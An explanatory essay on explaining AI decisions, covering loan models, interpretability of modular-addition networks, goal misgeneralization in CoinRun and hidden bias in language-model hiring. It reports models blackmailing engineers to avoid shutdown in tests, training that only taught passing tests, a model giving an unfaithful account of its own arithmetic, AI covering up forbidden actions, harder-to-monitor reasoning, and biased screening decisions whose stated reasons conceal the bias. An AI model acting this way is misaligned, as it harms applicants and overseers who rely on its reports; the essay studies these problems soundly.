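# Explaining the decisions of AI systems: why a known objective does not explain behaviour, and what explanation requirements deliver

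## What is explained when an automated decision is explained

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely makes, on behalf of an institution, such as whether to grant a loan, invite someone to an interview or flag an exam as copied. Many such systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its method from past examples. People who get an unwelcome result often ask for an explanation, and in some places the law entitles them to one. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that has developed in response. Its researchers do not agree on basic vocabulary, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) complain in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. One reason is that "explain this decision" can mean several things. The person asking may want to know what the institution was aiming at, how the system got from an application form to a refusal,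 whether the refusal was a mistake, or what to do next.

An invented lender makes it easier to keep these apart.

### What people choose and what training sets

The lender has records of 200,000 past loans, each marked as repaid or not, and wants a computer to sort new applications. Its staff first choose an objective, which is the quantity the system should improve. Here it is the accuracy of predictions about whether a borrower will repay. They then choose which past loans to use as data and which forty facts to include about each borrower. They also choose a design, in this case a small neural network, which is a set of simple calculations arranged in layers. The network calculates 64 intermediate numbers from the forty facts, 32 more from those 64, and a single probability of repayment from those 32. Finally, the staff choose a cut-off, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability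 is 0.90 or lower.

All of these are human-set parameters. For each one, somebody at the lender could in principle say who chose it and why.

The network also contains weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs as they pass from layer to layer. Counting the constants added along the way, this design has 4,737 of them, and nobody at the lender picks their values. Training does that. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson in the company's introductory course, gives the usual procedure, gradient descent, for the simplest kind of model, and it carries over to networks. The weights start as random numbers near zero. The program measures the error of the current predictions, works out which way to move the weights to reduce it, moves them a small amount, and repeats until the error stops falling. One step looks like this:

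new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

or, in symbols, w′ = w − η∇E(w). The gradient ∇E(w) is a list of 4,737 slopes, one for each weight, and each slope measures how fast the error would rise if that weight went up a little. The minus sign sends every weight the other way, downhill. The step size η is a small number that the staff choose.

Suppose the half-trained network gives a past borrower a 0.95 probability of repaying, but the records show that she defaulted. A common measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is about 3.0 for this borrower and would have been 0.05 had she repaid. One weight in the last layer is currently 0.300 and multiplies an intermediate number, which is 0.5 for her. The slope of this error for a last-layer weight is the predicted probability minus the true outcome (1 for repaid,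 0 for not), times the intermediate number, which here is (0.95 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.475. If the step size is 0.01, the weight moves from 0.300 to 0.29525. The same step adjusts the other 4,736 weights, and training consists of many thousands of such steps, usually averaged over batches of borrowers.

Training adjusts each weight in the network to lower the error. The arithmetic doesn't refer to prudence or to what makes a person a good risk, and a weight's new value means little apart from all the others. So an engineer can state exactly the rule by which the weights changed and still be unable to state the rule that the finished network applies to applicants. That rule exists, in the sense that the network computes something definite, but nobody ever wrote it down.

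Training could also have produced a different rule. According to Google's lesson, gradient descent always finds the single best solution for linear models. Neural networks have no such guarantee in general, and two training runs from different random starting points can produce models with different weights but similar accuracy. These models may disagree about a particular applicant. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) discusses this as predictive multiplicity.

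The word "parameter" is confusing because people use it both for numbers that people set and for numbers that the system learns. Engineers normally reserve it for the learned weights and call their own settings hyperparameters. *Linear regression*, a University of Milan teaching page, defines hyperparameters as "values that you control" and parameters as "values that the model calculates during training". The step size is a hyperparameter. Human-set parameters are a wider class, which also includes the objective, the data and the cut-off for refusal. A lender who says that people set "the parameters" of its system may be telling the truth about the cut-off but leaving out the 4,737 learned numbers that produce the score.

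### Objectives that nobody spelled out

The loan model has an objective that people chose and could write down. International definitions once described every AI system as having such an objective. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, offers its definition of an AI system as a common base for legislation in different countries. The original text of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defined an AI system as one that worked towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". On 8 November 2023 the OECD's Council changed the definition to a system that works "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs.

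The stated reason was technical accuracy. In a post on the revision, the OECD cited a scientific consensus that objectives may be explicit, as when a developer programs them directly, or implicit. It gave two examples of implicit objectives: a self-driving system that follows traffic rules without representing their purpose, which is to protect lives, and ChatGPT, whose objectives come partly from imitating human text and partly from training on human feedback. A later OECD post, *What is AI?*, adds that when objectives are implicit in training data, the engineer may not know what they are. According to the same post, one can still always trace a system's objectives back to a human who started its development.

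Suppose the lender trained the network to match its loan officers' past decisions instead of actual repayment. The explicit objective would be agreement with the officers. But the training data would also introduce an implicit objective, namely whatever the officers had been pursuing, including habits they would not have admitted to. The staff would not learn of this by reading the explicit objective.

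In its original form, the model does not have this complication. It is the kind of simple classifier that the OECD lists as having explicit, human-defined objectives, but how it turns an application into a score is still unclear. Resolving uncertainty about a system's objective does not resolve uncertainty about its method.

### Three sources of opacity

In the 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave what has become the standard explanation of why a refused applicant cannot see how the decision came about. Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that people often confuse.

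One reason an automated decision may go unexplained is deliberate secrecy. A lender, for example, may keep its model confidential so that competitors cannot copy it, or so that applicants cannot learn which answers to fake. Its staff may understand the model well but choose not to explain it.

Another obstacle is lack of technical knowledge. If the lender published its code and all 4,737 weights, most applicants couldn't use them, because reading code is a specialist skill. An applicant might get further with a programmer's help.

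The last source is the scale and complexity of learned models, which affects specialists too. Burrell's example was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A person describing the task would break it into parts, such as looking for a horizontal bar or a closed loop, but the network's intermediate layer does not divide the work that way. The same is true of the loan model, though it is small. Scoring one applicant takes 4,640 multiplications. A patient person could do them by hand in a few days and check every line, but would find nothing that resembled a reason. In larger networks even checking the arithmetic by hand is hopeless, since a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, as Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. The AI company Anthropic's language models are far larger again,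 and it wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies they learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for missing knowledge. Neither helps much with complexity, because no one has yet put into words the method that the lender would disclose and the expert would read. The common term "black box" blurs this distinction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it both for models too complicated for any human to comprehend and for proprietary models. A simple formula that a company hides is a black box only in the proprietary sense, and it stops being one once it is published. Afroogh and colleagues add that opacity depends on the observer, since a model can be clear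 to its developers but opaque to a banker or a borrower.

### What the explanation is for

Suppose the network gives an applicant named Ruth a 0.87 probability of repaying, and the lender refuses her. Whether an explanation is good depends on what she, or anyone else, intends to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justification, recourse and contestation.

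Justification is about whether the lender should be using this model at all. It concerns everyone the model scores, so Ruth's file is largely irrelevant. The relevant facts are how often the model has predicted correctly, how well it performs across different groups of applicants, and whether the information it uses is legitimate. Huang and Grote put the burden of proof on the developers and the institution, because an ordinary applicant cannot be expected to run a statistical validation. The public can reasonably demand assurance that competent people have done so.

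When Ruth seeks recourse, she accepts the refusal and wants a different answer next time, so she needs advice she can act on, such as paying off a credit card before reapplying. In Huang and Grote's hiring example, a rejected candidate learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Telling the same candidate that being three years younger would also have led to one may be true, but it is useless as recourse. The setting is cooperative because the applicant assumes that the model is sound and that the advice matches how the model works.

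Contestation concerns a decision already made. Ruth thinks the refusal was wrong and wants the lender to reverse it, so she needs evidence, which the lender may be reluctant to supply. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the former. Ruth has to spot the error herself. Information that serves recourse may not help her, because advice such as paying off a credit card presupposes that the refusal was correct at the time, which she disputes.

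But what does it mean for the refusal to be wrong? Freiesleben and colleagues give this a precise form. Let y be 1 if Ruth would in fact repay and 0 if she would not. A lender that wants to lend to people who repay would ideally just follow y, but nobody can observe y in advance. The next best thing is p(x), the true probability that someone with Ruth's recorded characteristics x repays, compared with a cut-off τ, which the lender has set at 0.90. The lender does not know p(x) either. It has an estimate from a trained model, p̂, applied to whatever its files contain, x̃. The decision that Ruth receives is therefore:

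approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise refuse

The refusal can be wrong for several reasons. The file x̃ may be inaccurate, for example because it lists someone else's missed payment. The model p̂ may give inaccurate estimates for people like Ruth even when the file is right. In either case the lender may be departing from its own policy, and Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision epistemically incorrect. Even if the file and the estimate are both right, Ruth may be someone who would have repaid. Of 100 applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.87, about 87 would repay, but the lender refuses all 100. It accepted that outcome when it chose τ. An applicant may object to the cut-off itself, but explaining the model's weights will not settle that objection, because people set the cut-off.

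### Two routes to an explanation, and whether it is true

If the lender decides to explain its refusals, it can build a model that people can follow, or keep the network and add an explanation afterwards.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can trace its actual calculation. According to Rudin, designers constrain the model's form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject, and no single definition fits every field. For the loans, it might be a points table. Every applicant starts with 60 points, loses 15 for each missed payment in the past two years, gains 10 for five years in the same job and loses 20 if debts exceed 40 per cent of income. The lender refuses anyone below 50. A machine-learning algorithm can still set the points from the same 200,000 loans, with the staff restricting it to tables of this form. If Ruth has two missed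 payments on file, six years in her job and modest debts, she scores 40. If one of the missed payments is not hers, she can work out for herself that she should have scored 55.

Interpretability is a matter of degree. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for the simplest models, such as short decision trees. A reader can understand individual coefficients in a regression on hundreds of inputs, but not the whole model.

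A post-hoc explanation leaves the network unchanged. A separate method examines the trained model and produces an account of what it did, often by changing the inputs and watching the output. One common type, feature attribution, assigns each input a share of the result. Another uses a simpler model that reproduces most of the network's decisions. Many of these methods work on any model, but they give Ruth a description of the calculation rather than the calculation itself, so somebody has to check whether the description is correct.

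The technical word for that correctness is faithfulness, which means that an explanation accurately represents the process that produced the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A letter telling Ruth that the lender refused her over missed payments is plausible, because lenders do care about missed payments, and it would be just as plausible if they had almost no effect on the network's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a further quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps its reader do what the reader set out to do.

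An explanation can agree with a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. Suppose the rule "refuse applicants from the northern districts" matches nine in ten of a network's decisions, but district is not among the network's forty inputs. The rule cannot describe what the network does. It matches the decisions because people in those districts tend to carry more debt, which is an input. Rudin would call such a rule a summary of the predictions, which seems a better name for it than "explanation".

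Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people also cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. It has to be tested against the model. If the letter gives missed payments as the reason, the lender can blank out that part of Ruth's file, run the network again and see how far the output moves from 0.87. A small change would be evidence against the letter, while a large one would support it without proving that the rest of the account is right. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model will ever be found, since any simplification loses something. They propose measuring faithfulness by degree, according to how far, and for which kinds of case, people can rely on an explanation.

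## Networks with a known objective: adding numbers and reaching a coin

For a few small networks, researchers have worked out the rule that training produced. The most thoroughly studied one only adds two numbers. Nobody disputes its purpose and anyone can check its answers, so only its method needs explaining.

### How one small network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network on which language models are built, to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 plus 50 is 37 (150 minus 113).

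The network takes in two numbers, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. It receives the numbers as bare labels, so nothing in the input shows that 50 comes after 49. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing. They trained it to give the correct answer a high probability, and used weight decay, which steadily pushes the weights towards smaller values. The network has only one layer but more than 220,000 weights, nearly fifty times as many as the invented loan model.

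The network first memorised the answers, so its accuracy on the training pairs quickly reached 100 per cent while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. The general method had been forming since about pass 1,400, though the error on both sets of pairs hardly changed as it formed, and weight decay later removed the memorised answers. In runs without weight decay or a similar restraint, the network never generalised. In a single training run, the network therefore used two different methods that were equally accurate on the training pairs.

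The general method is trigonometry. Take a whole number k, and let each step from one number to the next turn the hand of a clock by k/113 of a full circle. The number a then corresponds to the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It combines the stored values for a and b by the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching identity for sines, which together give the angle for a + b. Finally it turns that angle back by each candidate answer c. In the network that Nanda and colleagues took apart, the scores come close to

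score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where αₖ is the strength of each wave.

A cosine equals 1, its maximum, only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. For a = 100 and b = 50, the candidate c = 37 gives a + b − c = 150 − 37 = 113. This cancels the 113 in the denominator, so each angle is exactly k full turns and all five cosines equal 1. No other candidate does this. The table below compares 37 with two wrong answers, treating the five strengths as equal for simplicity.

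| Frequency k | Cosine for 37 | Cosine for 38 | Cosine for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The column for 45 shows why one wave would not be enough. Since 14 × 8 = 112, a candidate wrong by 8 is almost exactly a full turn away on the first wave, and its cosine there is 0.998. The waves for 35 and 52 lower its total.

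### How the researchers checked

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that quantities inside the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. The stored numbers for the inputs contained only six sizeable frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. They then fitted formulas to the network's parts. For 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer, a single frequency accounted for over 85 per cent of each unit's variation. The cosine formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c.

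A good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several standard methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which the usual analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions.

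Nanda and colleagues also tested their explanation by intervening in the network, and such a test is much harder to pass by luck. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error sharply, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the error by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged. When the researchers removed the part of the middle layer's output that carried the five waves, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers equal probability. These experiments meet Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that an explanation be tested against the model.

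The description is approximate, since 79 units fit it less well and it leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the scores unexplained. It also took a lot of manual work, on a network with one task whose correct answers were known beforehand.

### The same sums by another method

Another network trained on modular addition may not work the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared two designs. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer adjusts how much of each input it passes on. The other had attention fixed at a constant level. Both learned to add and arranged the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention added angles, as in the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The network with constant attention used a procedure that nobody had described before, which they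 named the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 1 lies on a line through the centre that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoint between 10 and 3 and the midpoint between 5 and 8 lie on the same line, and all three pairs add up to 1 on the clock. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line is nearest to the midpoint, which is the same as identifying which slice of the pizza the midpoint falls in.

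This goes wrong for numbers opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Using several circles with different spacings makes up for much of this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent right and the Clock network got 100 per cent.

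The two methods also produce different patterns of scores. The Pizza formula contains an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, so the score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two inputs, even though their sum does not. With single circles isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

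These two networks used different methods because their designs differed, but Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in the random starting weights can also lead to a different method. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza side by side, and others used no circle at all. Unlike loan models that disagree about an applicant, networks that add correctly by the Clock and by the Pizza give the same answer to every sum. Comparing their answers would therefore not reveal that a faithful explanation of one is false of the other.

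Such networks can seem more obscure than they are because of the tools used to study them. Networks that multiply modulo 113 seemed to need every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. The equivalent tool for multiplication shows that the network converts products into sums, as people once did with tables of logarithms. For example, modulo 113, 81 is 3⁴ and 7 is 3⁸, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3¹², which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same result, since 81 × 7 = 567 = 5 × 113 + 2.

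### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The toy networks of 2023 were trained on a single task. A language model learns arithmetic more or less as a by-product of predicting text, and it is far too large for anyone to fit formulas to its units by hand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in model with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which, then tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

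Given 36 + 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feeding into a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The last-digit path is a small piece of modular addition, with modulus 10 instead of 113.

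Circles also appear in other models that add. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that these models add by a version of the Clock. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes an addition module that computes several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it computes the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. The toy networks were therefore a better guide to larger models than their size might suggest, though nobody could have inferred any of this from the objective of predicting text.

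Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is a correct method taught in school. But when the researchers traced how Claude had produced 95 in that same conversation, they found the two paths again, so its explanation was plausible but unfaithful to the computation. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and having separately learned to do sums through the adjustment of its weights. A model's written reasons for turning down a job applicant may be unfaithful in the same way.

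There is good evidence that the model uses the last-digit feature to add. The feature was also active in text where nobody had asked for a sum, including a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, and adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, so the model could predict the year by adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

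Even so, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. The stand-in reproduces the real model imperfectly, and the graphs contain error terms that no one can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model drew on one part of a prompt and not another.

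### A reward for reaching a coin

All the systems described so far met their objectives, though by unexpected means. An objective may also fail to determine what a system will do when its surroundings change. The standard demonstration is a video game experiment that predates the current generation of language models.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program, called an agent, to play the game CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, next to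 a wall.

They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level.

On every training level, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have equalled the reward for getting the coin. Either reward would have produced the same adjustments to the weights, so nothing in the training could favor the coin over the right-hand end. The researchers had also written the reward correctly. A system trained on a badly written objective scores high for behaviour nobody wanted, whereas this agent scored low on the reward used to train it.

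A success rate alone might have hidden the problem. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels, but a trivial program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, ran into the coin in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

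"Go right" only describes the agent's behaviour from outside. The agent might instead have learned to head for the wall, which would have looked the same in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and each time went straight through and kept going, which supports "go right". The agent also had a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin from the same reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

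The researchers saw the same ambiguity in a maze where the agent had learned to reach a yellow line. When they tested it with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so colour counted for more than shape. Nobody could have predicted that preference just from knowing that the objective was to reach the yellow line.

Changing the training data improved the agent's behaviour even though the reward stayed the same. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. Random placement helps only if the designer has already thought that the coin might move. Armstrong and colleagues promote their proprietary method,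 which works out two candidate rewards and lets a person pick the right one. It raised the success rate to 71.70 per cent, but their agent first had to explore 50 of the altered levels.

### Good behaviour that does not carry over

Language models have shown a related weakness. In tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools. As in CoinRun, training had not covered the situation in which the model failed, although here nobody has identified a substitute goal as simple as "go right".

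Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant faced a temptation very similar to those in the tests and did not give in. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced its average rate of misbehaviour, across tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of such examples.

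But this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situation. It mostly taught the model to pass this type of test. Kutasov and colleagues regard that as a risk in itself, because a developer who trains on a test loses a way to detect the problem while removing little of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

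Training material that looked less like the test worked better. In one set of conversations, the user rather than the assistant faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave careful advice. Training on three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did best on the audits' overall measure of misbehaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

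These are Anthropic's measurements of its own models in invented scenarios, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave in real use. The comparison between training sets is more informative. All the sets were meant to teach good behaviour, but they differed greatly in how far that behaviour generalised. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. They learned which set worked by training and testing models, much as Langosco and colleagues had to move the coin to find out what their agent would do.

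### How far reverse engineering has got

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the study of 36 + 59, no longer treats a complete account of a model as its main goal. Lindsey (2026), the study's lead author, explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to try to break models down into understandable parts and describe how these work together. A full account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Neel Nanda of the modular addition study, had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

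There were other reasons for the change besides difficulty. AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted. Reading what a model writes is also becoming a less dependable way to find out. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

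Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up too early on studying a network's own units. People who examined the last layer of an early image model could make sense of almost none of its units. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of these units are easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most units even in models with trillions of weights.

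*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives him some support. In its tests on language models, single units generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. But knowing what a unit responds to is not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer. In the modular addition network, a list of 433 units and their frequencies would have explained little without the identity that connects them.

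Much of the newer work tries to turn a model's internal activity into words. Earlier tools, such as the graphs used for 36 + 59, produce complex output that experts have to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that produces ordinary text instead. A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though they call the result preliminary. Part of the improvement comes from filtering out spurious words, which shows that readable output can be wrong. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

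## Language models that give reasons for hiring decisions

An employer that screens job applications with a language model can ask it why it rejected someone, which is not possible with the loan network or the modular addition network. The answer usually concerns experience, skills and fit. But it may not describe how the model reached its decision, so the employer may still need a separate explanation method. Claude, for example, gave a fluent account of how it added 36 and 59, but the account described a calculation it had not performed.

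### How a model produces its reasons

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on all the text so far, including the employer's instructions, the résumé and anything it has already written. The program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

If the employer asks for reasons after the decision, the model continues with words that are likely to follow the text so far, which contains a résumé, the answer "No" and a request for reasons. Later steps can use some of the intermediate numbers from earlier ones, so an accurate report is possible but not guaranteed.

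If the employer asks for a chain of thought first, the reasoning can affect the decision because the model processes it before deciding. Let x be the instructions and the résumé, r the written reasoning and d the decision. The model produces r with probability P(r | x) and then d with probability P(d | x, r). Since x appears in both expressions, an applicant's name can influence the decision in two ways. It can change which strengths and weaknesses the model writes down, or it can change the decision directly, even if the reasoning stays the same. The reasoning doesn't have to mention the name in either case.

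The usual training does not prevent this, because no stage of it compares a model's stated reasons with the actual causes of its decisions. A model first learns to imitate human text, in which people who explain a rejection write about qualifications and hardly ever about race. Human raters then reward the answers they prefer, without being able to see the computation behind them. Training on problems with checkable solutions rewards the right final answer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), which explores training that does make this comparison, warns that the explanations models give on request are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision.

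Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that the design of these models creates a further obstacle. A transformer makes many calculations in parallel, and several may contribute to one answer, whereas a written argument presents considerations one at a time. Deleting a written step often leaves the answer unchanged because the network can reach it in another way.

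### The same résumé under two names

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how a candidate's apparent race and gender affect automated screening. They took 120 real résumés from the information technology category of an existing collection and dropped nine very long ones. They gave each remaining résumé to a model several times and asked it whether to interview the applicant, changing only the name and pronouns so that the applicant seemed to be Black or White, and male or female. Any consistent difference in interview rates must therefore come from the name and pronouns.

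Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement of principles, and the main results average over the four. The warnings seemed to work in a bare version of the task, where the racial gap was close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page. When they allowed only a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

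The models also favoured women over men, generally by a smaller margin. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the language about diversity from Meta's text, which suggests that this language was not the main cause.

Asking the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the measurable racial gap, so writing the reasoning changed who got an interview. The gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10 per cent.

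The models' stated reasons still did not reveal the bias. In the conditions where interview rates differed significantly, Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o read them. They found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, in a setting where its interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never acknowledged either as a factor.

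One of the flipped résumés belonged to a military IT specialist with about 20 years' experience and a degree in electrical engineering. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams (she/her). It mentioned the government background and the unpolished format, but described the skills as transferable and the candidate as "interview-worthy despite some format issues". The model rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker (he/him). It listed much the same strengths, but cited the format, the government background and a lack of modern technology experience as reasons for the rejection. It also pointed out that Baker had not specified a location, which it did not mention for Williams.

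This pair proves little on its own, because a borderline decision may flip after almost any change to a prompt, and these two names differ in both race and gender. The evidence of bias is the imbalance across the whole set of résumés. But a reader who saw only Baker's rejection would find nothing wrong with it, because a recruiter could reasonably care about every weakness it lists.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

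Since the warnings had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information from the models' internal activity. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they recorded the average activity in each layer for texts about Black people and for texts about White people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that corresponds to race. The activity v for any new résumé has a position along this direction, written ⟨v, u⟩. The edit moves that position to b, the midpoint between the two groups, and leaves everything else alone:

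v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

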